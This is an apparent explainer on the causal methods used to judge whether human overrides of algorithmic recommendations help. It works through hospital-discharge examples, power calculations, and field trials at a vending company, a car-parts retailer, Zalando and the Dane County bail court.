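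A hospital that will not forbid overrides can instead make them harder or easier with a cap, a cost or a prompt. This is an encouragement design, which Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, describes as the usual choice when a human makes the final decision or when compelling people would be unethical. Suppose a compulsory one-page form halves the override rate to 10%, and doctors give up all 50 overrides for robust patients and 50 of the 150 for frail patients. Complications rise from 16.75% to 17.5%. Dividing this 0.75-point rise by the ten-point fall in the override rate gives an effect of −7.5 points per override. That is the right number for deciding whether to keep the form, but it understates the average benefit of overrides by a third, because the overrides doctors kept were all for frail patients, who benefit more from them.

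If the hospital adds a locked arm, the three arms show how the benefit changes as doctors override more:

| Arm | Override rate | Complication rate | Effect per added override, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0% | 19% | |
| Form required | 10% | 17.5% | −15 |
| Free | 20% | 16.75% | −7.5 |

The overrides doctors still make despite the form have twice the effect of those it deters, and the average of the two is again −11.25. Zhao and colleagues' vending-machine experiment also had three such arms, but used a cap instead of a form. Such trials can violate the exclusion restriction. A form that makes a doctor think longer about a patient may improve the patient's care even if the doctor then agrees to the discharge. When the decision is a quantity, such as how much stock to load, a cap can change both the number of adjustments and the size of those people still make.

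### Randomising the recommendation

The hospital could also leave the doctors' powers unchanged and randomly show "discharge" or "stay" as the program's recommendation for borderline patients. The doctors' responses determine what the trial can measure. McLaughlin and Spiess treat the recommendation as an instrument and classify responses by what the human would decide in a given case under each recommendation and under none. With two possible decisions, there are eight patterns, which they group into four types.

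| Type | Screen shows "discharge" | Screen shows nothing | Screen shows "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Ignore | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge |
| Comply | Discharge | Either | Stay |
| Defy | Stay | Either | Discharge |
| Change | Stay | Discharge | Stay |
| Change | Discharge | Stay | Discharge |

Each type describes a case, so the same doctor may comply for a patient with an unclear infection and ignore the recommendation for a patient who is plainly confused. "Change" covers the odd cases in which any recommendation, whichever way it points, flips the decision the doctor would have made alone.

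McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended action. This is the monotonicity condition again, which rules out defying and changing. They defend it by arguing that sensible people defy an algorithm only if it is badly designed, if its errors are correlated with what they privately know, or if they have a motive to work against it. To describe any case, we then need to know only what the human would decide without a recommendation and whether the human complies.

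If recommendations never push doctors toward the opposite decision, a doctor who sees "discharge" and keeps the patient would also have kept the patient after seeing "stay" or no recommendation. Every override therefore falls in the "ignore" type. Randomizing the recommendation changes decisions only in the "comply" cases, which include no overrides to evaluate.

Suppose that of the 1,000 patients, doctors keep 200 in hospital and discharge 400 regardless of what the screen shows. For the other 400, of whom 100 are frail, they follow the screen's recommendation. Showing "stay" instead of "discharge" prevents 15 complications among these 400, so the overall complication rate falls by 1.5 points. Dividing by 0.4, the share of patients whose treatment depends on the screen, gives an effect of −3.75 points. This is a sound estimate of the effect of an extra night on patients about whom the doctors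 had no firm view. The overrides, at −11.25 points each, concern other patients, so the trial's estimate would be the same even if they were useless or harmful.

Such a trial is better suited to improving the program. McLaughlin and Spiess propose assigning each case at random to one of several recommendation rules and then, for each kind of case, keeping the recommendation that led to the best outcomes. This method requires that people respond to a given recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. The types may also change as people gain experience with an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) focus on this problem in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

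McLaughlin and Spiess's own experiment shows what is needed to judge overrides when only the recommendations vary. They recruited 1,083 people online for a hiring game and randomly assigned each person either no algorithm or one of four recommendation rules. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants saw which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. Job and personality type together determined whether an applicant was good. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

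Without an algorithm, participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time. One group saw recommendations from the rule that would make the fewest errors if followed blindly, with 76% of its recommendations correct. These participants departed from 19.7% of the recommendations and were right 76.2% of the time, so their departures did about as much harm as good. Another rule ignored the engineers and focused on the applicants people were unsure about. Participants departed from its recommendations more often, in 25.6% of cases, but were right 81.6% of the time, and those departures helped. Random assignment showed how well people did under each rule, but judging the departures also required knowing what would have happened under either decision. A hospital never knows this, but the researchers did because they had invented the applicants.

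### How many patients each trial needs

Randomising the right to override and randomising requests both lead to −11.25 points, but they need very different numbers of patients. By convention, researchers plan for 80% power at the 5% level. That means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as they expect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For that, the expected difference has to be 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 times its standard error, using the values in *Statistical primer*. Solving for the size of each group gives the formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

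n = 2.802² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the complication rates in the two groups. If the hospital randomises the right to override, the rates are 16.75% and 19%:

n = 7.851 × (0.1394 + 0.1539) / 0.0225² ≈ 4,550 patients per arm.

If it randomises requests, they are 21.25% and 32.5%:

n = 7.851 × (0.1673 + 0.2194) / 0.1125² ≈ 240 requests per group.

Doctors make a request for one patient in five, so collecting 480 requests takes about 2,400 patients. The lock trial needs 9,100.

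The gap comes from dilution, because four fifths of the patients in the lock trial get the same treatment in both arms and add noise without adding any difference. David McKenzie gives the usual rule in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*: if only a share of a group takes up a treatment, the required sample is proportional to one over the square of that share. At 20%, the sample must be 25 times as large, which would raise 240 patients per group to 6,000. The actual figure is lower because complications are rarer among all patients than among those whom doctors want to keep, and rarer outcomes vary less.

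The penalty gets worse as overrides get rarer. In a second trial at Zalando, Huelden and colleagues randomised about five million combinations of product and country before anyone knew which ones managers would want to discount. Managers' discounts went through the approval process for only about 7% of them. At that rate, the square rule implies a factor of about 200. The researchers knew which products had discounts awaiting them, even in the blocked group, so they got around the problem by also analysing those products separately. A hospital could copy this by asking doctors in the locked arm to write down what they would have done. Researchers could then identify the would-be overrides in both arms, as long as the doctors' written answers matched what they would actually have done.

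McKenzie adds that the rule is too pessimistic when people take up a treatment in the cases where it does the most good, as the hospital's doctors do. If they had overridden recommendations for the same number of randomly chosen patients, each override would have been worth only 4.5 points, the arms would have differed by 0.9 points, and the lock trial would have needed about 29,000 patients per arm.

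These figures assume that the hospital randomly assigns each patient separately. It may prefer to assign each doctor to one arm, since it is confusing for a doctor to be able to override for one patient but not the next. But a doctor's patients tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. *Power calculations*, a guide from the anti-poverty research network J-PAL, gives an example with 50 people in each cluster (here, a doctor's patients) and 7% of the variation in outcomes lying between clusters. The required sample is then about four times as large as it would be if people were assigned individually.

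Even a trial of the planned size would show little more than the direction of the effect. If the estimate were exactly −11.25 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −19 to −3 in either design. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many patients.

### The price of blocking requests

The trial of requests is efficient because it concentrates on cases in which a human has objected, but this also makes it hard to defend. A doctor has examined a patient and recorded that the patient should stay, and the hospital sends the patient home because of a coin toss. If the doctors are as good as in this example, blocking 240 requests causes about 27 complications.

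The lock trial does more harm to patients than the trial of requests. Its locked arm contains about 910 patients whom doctors would have kept in hospital, and sending them home causes about 102 additional complications. This harm is less visible because nobody has to refuse a doctor's objection. But doctors may reasonably feel a difference between working under a rule and being overruled at random about a patient they have just seen, and patients may feel the same.

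A hospital can reduce the number of refusals by blocking fewer than half the requests. If it blocks one in five, it needs about 810 requests instead of 480 for the same statistical power, but refuses only 162 of them. It can also exempt cases that the doctor marks as urgent, or restrict the lottery to requests that look least likely to help. Zalando's first trial limited the business risk in this second way, by including only the half of the managers' proposals with the worst predicted effect on profit margins. The result then applies only to the kinds of cases included, so a trial that exempts urgent cases can't show whether doctors are right about them.

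If the hospital cannot refuse override requests, it can still use an encouragement design. J-PAL recommends this design for programmes that people already believe to be effective, because everyone keeps access and only the encouragement varies. The hospital would then learn only about marginal overrides, the ones that the encouragement changes, and the difference between groups would be diluted. A form that lowers the override rate from 20% to 10% changes treatment for one patient in ten, half as many as a lock does.

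Doctors who know about the lottery may also make different requests. Olsen, Bell and Nichols (2018), in *Using Preferred Applicant Random Assignment (PARA) to Reduce Randomization Bias*, describe a similar problem in trials of social programmes, where random assignment can change who takes part. At the hospital, a doctor who expects to lose half the time may stop asking for robust patients. If all the requests were then for frail patients, the trial would report −15 points per override. That figure would be correct for those requests but would overstate the benefit of the overrides doctors normally make. Other doctors might ask more freely because the decision is no longer theirs alone, or avoid the lottery by ordering a test that keeps the patient in overnight.

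Zalando avoided this by not telling the managers who proposed the discounts that a trial was under way. A hospital could hardly do the same, because a doctor will notice that a patient has gone home. But it can compare the request rate during the trial with the override rate before it. A fall from 20% to 15% would suggest that doctors had become choosier, although a steady rate would not prove that they were still requesting overrides for the same kinds of patients.

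## What have field experiments on the right to override found?

Researchers have randomised the right to override at a Chinese vending-machine company, an American car-parts retailer and Zalando. Unrestricted overrides lowered average sales at the vending company and average profit at the car-parts retailer. At Zalando, blocking every override sharply cut revenue from the affected products but had no clear effect on profit. At all three companies, though, some kinds of override did much better than others.

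### A limit of two overrides per vending machine

Zhao and colleagues reported the newest of these trials in July 2026. They randomly assigned each of the 553 workers to one of three rules. Compared with allowing no overrides, allowing unlimited overrides reduced stock by 1.95% and sales by 1.19%. A limit of two downward changes per machine reduced stock by 1.28% without harming sales.

The company might accept slightly lower sales if it also threw away fewer expired sandwiches, but unrestricted overrides look like an expensive way to reduce stock. Workers with limited overrides achieved two thirds of the same reduction, and if they really lost no sales, the remaining third cost the company 1.19% of its sales.

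These headline figures come without margins of error, so "without harming sales" may mean that sales fell by too little for the trial to detect. If the limited workers' cuts had reduced sales as much per unit of stock removed as the free workers' cuts did, sales would have fallen by 0.78%. The case for the limit is strong only if the trial was precise enough to rule out a fall of about that size. The trial's precision depends mainly on the number of workers, rather than the number of machines they serve.

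### Does the limit make workers choose better products?

Zhao and colleagues think that workers who are allowed few overrides save them for the products where they add the most value, and report that local average treatment effects confirm this. To estimate these effects, the analyst divides each rule's effect on sales by the number of overrides, as in the hospital trial. If the average override does less harm under the limit, workers subject to it seem to have picked better products to override.

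That conclusion also assumes that the effect of one override doesn't depend on how many others the worker makes in the same machine. Suppose a machine holds four brands of iced tea, and customers don't mind which one they get. The algorithm recommends ten bottles of each, and 30 people will want tea before the next delivery. The worker thinks 40 bottles is too many. Under the limit, the worker halves the stock of two brands, which leaves 30 bottles and loses no sales. With free overrides, the worker halves all four, which leaves 20 bottles and loses ten sales, or 2.5 per override.

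The overrides look better under the limit, even though the worker can't have chosen better brands. The four brands are interchangeable, so halving any two would have had the same result.

In real vending machines, sales of one product also depend partly on what else is inside. KrASIA's *Smart vending cabinets bring a fresh face to retail in China* describes one operator, Feng'E Zushi, whose cabinets have a fixed capacity and nearly all hold a different mix of drinks, snacks and ready-to-eat food. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, study how to run experiments on stock systems with many items, limited capacity and sales that are lost when an item runs out. They note that firms still use randomised experiments too little in managing stock.

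Zhao and colleagues randomised workers rather than products, so products in the same machine should normally fall under the same rule. The comparison of the three rules is therefore still fair, and the company needs that comparison to choose a rule. However, the difference in outcomes between rules divided by the number of overrides is not a reliable measure of how well workers choose.

The limit may also change the overrides themselves, because a worker who can cut only two products may cut each of them more deeply. If free workers reduced six products per machine and limited workers reduced two, each limited cut would have to be about twice as large, since the limited workers achieved two thirds of the total reduction. Counting overrides would miss this difference. A worker might also cut a product they would otherwise have left alone, for example by removing most of the bread instead of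 taking one bottle off each of six drinks. The limit would then add some overrides while preventing others, which breaks the monotonicity condition for comparing the limited and free arms. Since the limit covers only downward changes, it may also alter the balance between cutting stock and adding it.

A further trial could test the workers' choices directly. Workers would list every cut they wanted to make in a machine, in order of preference. The company would then make the top two cuts in some machines and two cuts chosen at random from the list in others. If workers know which cuts matter most, the machines with their top two should do better. If it doesn't matter which product is cut, as with the four brands of tea, the two groups of machines should do equally well.

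### Car-parts buyers who kept slow sellers

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported the first well-known randomised trial of this kind in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), a retailer's algorithm used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The buyers who decided what the stores stocked rejected more than half of the algorithm's choices and kept the products.

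In the trial, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products and lasted 12 months. It needed to be long because a store in this business turns over its stock only about once a year, so a few weeks would have recorded very few sales of any one part.

Stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than stores that followed the algorithm. This difference measures the value of the right to override, not the effect per override.

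Kesavan and Kushwaha then divided the products by life-cycle stage. The buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23% on growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining products. The overall effect on profit was negative because the great majority of car parts are mature or declining.

Suppose growth-stage parts would bring in 10% of the retailer's profit if the algorithm made every decision. A 23% gain on those parts would add 2.3% to total profit. For total profit to fall by 5.77%, the buyers' overrides must have reduced profit on all other parts by about 9%. If products don't affect one another's sales, allowing overrides only for growth-stage parts would raise total profit by 2.3% compared with using the algorithm alone. A manager who saw only the average effect would block all overrides and miss that gain.

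Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the algorithm to learn from, while buyers can ask their suppliers about it. Car dealers replace parts while a car is under warranty and buy them from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers learn early which parts are failing. In interviews, the researchers heard that buyers and suppliers share such information all the time.

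The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't vary who talked to suppliers. The algorithm may instead have been too quick to remove new products, so that anybody who kept them would have done well. To separate the two explanations, the retailer could compare the buyers' choices with a simple rule that never removes a growth-stage part. If the rule earned as much, the buyers' information would have added nothing. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest a different division of labour, in which buyers choose the products to stock and the algorithm decides which stores should carry them.

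### Deeper discounts at Zalando

Huelden and colleagues describe their two trials in much more detail in a March 2024 discussion paper. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, based on forecast demand at 15 possible discount levels. Category managers who want a deeper discount must propose the same one for every country. During the period studied, their interventions covered about 7% of daily prices, which accounted for about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. The gap between the revenue and profit shares may reflect only which products the managers pick.

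The first trial covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days and included only the half of the interventions that Zalando's forecasts ranked lowest. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked interventions of every quality. In both, the researchers randomised clusters of similar products within a country, so if a customer reacts to a higher price on one pair of boots by buying another, both pairs will usually be in the same arm.

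Huelden and colleagues estimated the effects of blocking overrides by comparing how outcomes changed in the blocked and unblocked groups between the two weeks before the trial and the trial itself. The table gives the effects of blocking, so a positive number for profit means that overrides had been reducing profit. Standard errors, in percentage points, are in brackets.

| Interventions blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
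|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: lower-ranked half | −65% (1.8) | −60% (1.9) | +237% (29.8) |
| Second trial: all approved interventions | −39% (3.2) | −38% (4.2) | −13% (8.5) |
| Second trial: lower-ranked half only | −27% (4.1) | −21% (3.5) | +11% (9.9) |
| Second trial: higher-ranked half only | −50% (3.8) | −51% (5.4) | −32% (11.0) |

The 237% increase is less dramatic than it looks, because Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the absolute value of the profit that the products would have made with the overrides in place. A group of products would show a 237% increase if it went from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137, or from a profit of €100 to one of €337. When the researchers split this sample in two by predicted quality, profit with the overrides in place was negative in one of the halves. The first trial is good evidence that these discounts reduced profit during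 the 15 days, but the percentage is a poor guide to the amount of money involved.

In the second trial, blocking all the approved interventions changed profit on those products by an estimated −12.7% (95% confidence interval about −29% to +4%). Huelden and colleagues correctly call this no significant effect, but the interval ranges from a large benefit of the managers' discounts to a small harm. A simple comparison of the two groups during the trial gives a bigger fall of about 30%, which is less reliable because the blocked products were already earning roughly 22% less than the others before the trial, apparently by chance.

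Across all five million combinations of product and country, blocking overrides reduced sales by 5.5% and had no significant effect on revenue or profit. It also lowered average prices by 0.3%, even though it raised them by about 14% on the products whose discounts it stopped. Huelden and colleagues believe that the algorithm offset these increases by lowering other prices. If so, blocking an override changed the recommendations for products that no manager had overridden. That would make the effect per override harder to define, because the algorithm's recommendation for one product would depend on which overrides were in force for other products.

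### Can a company predict which overrides will help?

Zalando ranked the interventions by comparing the forecast profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price. The ranking had some predictive value in both trials. In the first, blocking interventions raised profit 58% less in the upper half of that sample than in the lower half. In the second, blocking the higher-ranked half reduced profit by 32%, while blocking the lower-ranked half raised it by a statistically insignificant 11%. If these two estimates were independent, the standard error of the 43-point gap between them would be about 15 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

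The size of the effect is much less certain. The lower-ranked half of the interventions in the second trial were the same kind as all those in the first. Blocking them raised profit by 237% in the first trial and 11% in the second. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second result is insignificant because the sample was smaller, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 30%, far below 237%. The gap may be partly due to differences in the discounts, since blocking them raised prices by about 30% in the first trial and 14% in the second. The two profit increases are also percentages of different bases. To learn how much it would earn by filtering its managers' discounts, a company would need to repeat the trial in several seasons.

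Zalando's algorithm is meant to choose the most profitable price, but it must obey safety limits on how deep a discount can be and how much a price can change in a week. Managers can exceed these limits, so Zalando's own forecasts can favour a manager's price. Huelden and colleagues believe that this accounts for the difference between good and bad interventions. They attribute the bad ones mostly to overconfidence and to setting one discount for every country. When they blocked interventions, prices did vary more between countries.

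If they are right, some of the good overrides may need no private information, because the algorithm would have chosen a similar discount had its limits allowed it. Zalando could then get the same benefit by loosening the limits. The counterargument is that the limits exist because forecasts are unreliable for prices far from any the company has tried. When a manager independently proposes a deep discount, that is some evidence that the forecast is right. Zalando could test this by loosening the limits for a random set of products and checking whether the deep discounts work only where a manager also asked for one.

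### Were the humans pursuing the measured outcome?

Category managers at Zalando told the researchers that they sometimes use discounts to correct overstocking. Two weeks of profit may be the wrong way to judge those discounts. Suppose Zalando has 100 winter coats that cost it €50 each. At the algorithm's price of €80, it sells ten during the trial, for a profit of €300. At the manager's price of €60, it sells 25, for a profit of €250, so the override appears to cost €50. At the end of the season, the company clears the remaining coats at €30, losing €20 on each. The algorithm's price leaves 90 coats and the manager's leaves 75. Over the whole season, the company loses €1,500 with the algorithm's price and €1,250 with the manager's, so the override saved €250.

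This example may favor the managers too much, because the algorithm takes limited stock into account when it sets prices. Still, blocking the discounts cut unit sales by 65% in the first trial, and the retailer still had to sell or dispose of the unsold clothes. A trial that followed the same products to the end of the season would show whether the discounts were a mistake or an early clearance.

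At the vending company, the measured outcomes were stock and sales, but workers may care about other things, such as having a lighter load of drinks to carry. Zhao and colleagues found the largest gains for products with high incentives, which suggests that workers' motives matter as well as their knowledge. If so, the company might improve overrides by changing how it pays people, even without a limit.

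*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car loans, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The gap was wider at thresholds where the underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. The trial compared a human process with an algorithmic one, so it doesn't measure the effect of letting humans override the algorithm.

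### Which overrides helped?

The evidence that overrides help is clearest for new products. At the car-parts retailer, the overrides that raised profit were those on growth-stage products, which were also among the products with the largest gains in the vending trial. The two companies sell very different things, but in both cases the algorithm had little sales history to learn from. Experienced workers also gained more than others in the vending trial. Zhao and colleagues used such differences to simulate a personalised policy, which increased the simulated probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. The company would need another trial to confirm that figure.

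Humans don't always do better than algorithms on hard cases. In the car-loan experiment, human and algorithmic underwriters performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on the risky and complex ones. An underwriter may know nothing about a complex loan that the algorithm doesn't, whereas the car-parts buyers could get information by asking suppliers.

Another lending trial is more favourable to human judgment. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to lenders, and randomly gave half of the lenders a slider for adjusting the score. Sutherland (2021) reports in *Technology is changing lending* that late payment fell more and orders grew more after lenders departed from the model's recommended credit line. Because the lenders chose when to depart from the model, a comparison based on those departures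 could suffer from the usual selection bias unless it also relies on the random assignment of the slider.

Trials of human oversight in other industries often randomise something other than the right to override. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer-service workers and about 680,000 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while the rest handled such chats themselves. The difference between the groups therefore reflects both the agent's work and the workers' interventions. To isolate the effect of the interventions, the experiment would need a third group in which the agent worked without human intervention.

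*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) comes closer. At a large European savings bank, the researchers compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. They report that their findings on how the advice was produced go against the worry that humans override AI inefficiently. They also measured how far customers followed the advice. The exclusion restriction would fail if customers trusted advice more because a banker approved it, which may happen even when the banker changed nothing.

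## What can be learned when only the sight of the recommendation is randomised?

A researcher can hardly block a judge's overrides for two weeks, as a retailer can with its managers. Where the law leaves the decision to a human, an experimenter can often randomise only whether that person sees the recommendation. Such a trial has no equivalent of the hospital's locked arm, because nobody in it carries out every recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that researchers can still measure how seeing the recommendation changes the number of mistakes people make. They can also set limits on how many more or fewer mistakes the algorithm would make alone.

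### The trial in Dane County

Their main example is a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner, who acts as the judge, chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. The choice doesn't fully determine who goes home. Some people pay the bail, and others get a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration authorities want them held. Here, "release" means a signature bond.

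The algorithm is the Public Safety Assessment, developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), it uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest, and it flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources to recommend a bail decision and a level of supervision. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

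From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation (Z = 1) or no printout (Z = 0). The researchers could compute the recommendation A for every case, including those where the judge did not see it.

### Scoring decisions against one missing outcome

Each case has two potential decisions, D(1) if the judge has the printout and D(0) if the judge does not. Each case also has a baseline outcome, Y(0), which is 1 if the person would reoffend after release and 0 otherwise. A person counts as reoffending if police arrest or cite them for a new crime. The zero in D(0) means that the judge has no printout, while the zero in Y(0) means that the judge releases the person.

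Any decision then falls into one of four groups.

| | Judge releases | Judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend if released | True negative | False positive |
| Would reoffend if released | False negative | True positive |

We can fill in only the middle column from the court's records. Once the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved after release, which is the selective labels problem again.

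People disagree about how bad the two mistakes are, so Ben-Michael and colleagues give them separate weights. A false negative costs 1 and a false positive costs ℓ (the relative loss). The average loss of a way of making decisions is

loss = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives.

If ℓ = 1, the loss is the plain error rate. If ℓ = 2, one needless cash bail is as bad as two releases that end in a new crime. Data cannot determine which ℓ a county should use, but the county can find out which values would change its decision.

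### Why the change in errors is known when the errors are not

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to each arm, with these results.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended (false negatives) | 180 | 150 |
| Released and did not reoffend (true negatives) | 570 | 550 |
| Given cash bail (baseline outcome unseen) | 250 | 300 |

In the hidden arm, the 250 people given cash bail could include anywhere from 0 to 250 false positives, so the judge's error rate could be anywhere from 18% to 43%. In the shown arm, the same reasoning gives a range of 15% to 45%. The second range contains the first, so the two ranges do not seem to show whether the recommendation helped.

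The coin toss makes the arms alike on average, so both contain the same number of people who would not reoffend if released. Each of these people is either a true negative or a false positive. The shown arm has 20 fewer true negatives, so it must have 20 more false positives, however many the hidden arm has. With 30 fewer false negatives and 20 more false positives, the judge makes ten fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases when the recommendation is shown.

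In symbols, FP, TN and FN are the shares of false positives, true negatives and false negatives in an arm. Randomisation guarantees that

FP(shown) + TN(shown) = Pr(Y(0) = 0) = FP(hidden) + TN(hidden),

and therefore

FP(shown) − FP(hidden) = −[TN(shown) − TN(hidden)].

The published article has the wrong sign in the corresponding line, but the theorem that follows it is correct:

loss(shown) − loss(hidden) = [FN(shown) − FN(hidden)] − ℓ × [TN(shown) − TN(hidden)].

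Everything on the right-hand side comes from people whom the judge released, so the court's records contain it. In the example, the difference is −0.03 + 0.02ℓ, so showing the recommendation reduces the loss if ℓ is below 1.5 and increases it above that. A county that thinks needless cash bail is twice as bad as a release that ends in a new crime (ℓ = 2) should therefore hide this recommendation from its judges.

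### What could go wrong

The argument allows the judge's decisions to depend on private information. It also doesn't require monotonicity, so it still works if some recommendations push the judge in the opposite direction. But the printout must affect the arrested person's behaviour only by changing the judge's choice between release and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the trial single-blind because the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge has seen the recommendation.

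This condition may not have held exactly in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prosecution and defence lawyers also had access to the printout. A defence lawyer who saw a high score might have warned the client more sternly about missing court.

Supervision is a more serious worry. Judges in the county can also impose monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders, which Ben-Michael and colleagues leave out of their analysis. The printout includes advice on supervision. Suppose it leads judges to release the same people as before but supervise them more closely, and this stops ten people per 1,000 from reoffending. False negatives fall by ten and true negatives rise by ten, so the formula also gives ten fewer false positives. With ℓ = 1, the judges seem to make 20 fewer mistakes, although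 they are no better at choosing whom to release.

The printout for one case must also not affect decisions in other cases. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues keep only each person's first arrest during the study. A judge could still gradually learn how the algorithm scores people and apply that knowledge in cases without a printout.

### Limits on what the algorithm would do alone

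To decide whether a judge should be allowed to override the algorithm, a county needs to compare the judge who sees the recommendation with the algorithm acting alone. The trial has no arm in which the algorithm acts alone, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case. Here are the same 2,000 people, divided by recommendation.

| Recommendation | What happened | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
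| Release | Released, reoffended | 130 | 110 |
| Release | Released, did not reoffend | 420 | 470 |
| Release | Given cash bail | 100 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Released, reoffended | 50 | 40 |
| Cash bail | Released, did not reoffend | 150 | 80 |
| Cash bail | Given cash bail | 150 | 230 |

In the shown arm, the judge followed 810 recommendations. The algorithm alone would have made the same decisions in those cases, so only the 190 overrides matter for the comparison.

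In 120 of them, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail. The court then saw whether these people reoffended. Forty did, so the judge was wrong in 40 cases and the algorithm was wrong in the other 80. On these cases, the algorithm alone would have made 40 more mistakes than the judge.

In the other 70 overrides, the judge set cash bail against a recommendation to release. The algorithm alone would have made 70 more mistakes than the judge if all 70 defendants would have reoffended, and 70 fewer if none would have. The lenient overrides add 40 to this difference, so overall the algorithm would have made between 30 fewer and 110 more mistakes than the judge per 1,000 cases.

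The hidden arm narrows this range. Of the 650 people there whom the algorithm would release, 130 reoffended after release. The shown arm has 650 people of the same kind, so at least 130 would have reoffended if the judge had released them all. Only 110 did, so at least 20 of the 70 people given cash bail would have reoffended. The algorithm's disadvantage on the harsh overrides is then at least 20 − 50 = −30, and its overall disadvantage is between 10 and 110 mistakes. In this example, the judge who can override does better than the algorithm alone, but the exact difference is unknown.

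For other values of ℓ, the algorithm's disadvantage per 1,000 cases lies between 30ℓ − 20 and 80ℓ + 30. When ℓ exceeds two thirds, the lower limit is positive, so the judge is certainly better. For smaller values, either could be better. The upper limit is always positive, so the data can never show that the algorithm is better.

The bounds get closer together as judges agree more with the algorithm, though only harsh overrides affect the distance between them. Each harsh override adds 1 to the algorithm's disadvantage if the person would have reoffended and subtracts ℓ otherwise, so it contributes at most 1 + ℓ to that distance. In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation set cash bail against it in 7.4% of cases, so with ℓ = 1 the bounds are at most about 15 percentage points apart, before allowing for sampling error.

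A second application, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, covers 3,521 sentencing cases from Pennsylvania in which judges had not seen the risk tool under study. In 27% of the cases, the judge imprisoned someone who the tool predicted would not reoffend. With ℓ = 1, these cases alone leave a range of more than 50 points, and the bounds were too wide to show whether judges or the tool made fewer mistakes.

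### Separating overrides from ordinary disagreement

In the hidden arm of the example, the judge released 200 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail. These releases show how often the judge and the algorithm disagree when each works alone, but they were not overrides because the judge had not seen the recommendations.

In the shown arm, two thirds of the people released in the 120 overrides of the same kind did not reoffend. This does not show that the judge knew when to distrust the algorithm, because the judge may have ignored the printout and released the same people as usual. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore subtract the results in the hidden arm from those in the shown arm, separately for each recommendation.

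When the algorithm recommended cash bail, showing the judge the recommendation reduced correct releases from 150 to 80 and mistaken releases from 50 to 40. The judge followed the algorithm more often, but most of the disagreements the judge gave up had been correct. A judge who used the recommendation well would have given up mainly the mistaken ones.

When the algorithm recommended release, the court can't see how many of the judge's cash bail decisions were right in either arm, but it can see how the numbers changed between arms. When the judge saw the recommendation, true negatives rose by 50, so needless cash bail fell by 50. False negatives fell by 20, so justified cash bail rose by 20. The judge therefore disagreed with release recommendations less often after seeing them, and a larger share of those disagreements were right.

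This subtraction measures how well the judge responds to the recommendation, not whether the judge's overrides improved on it. In the example, releases against the algorithm's advice were right twice as often as they were wrong, so with ℓ = 1 they were better than following that advice. Yet the judge did even better on the same kinds of cases without seeing the advice.

### What the Dane County data show

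Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. The score had a modest influence on the judges' decisions.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Released despite a recommendation of cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Set cash bail despite a recommendation to release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

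Showing judges the score raised their agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Overall use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% without the score to 25.6% with it, because the judges disagreed less often in both the lenient and the harsh direction.

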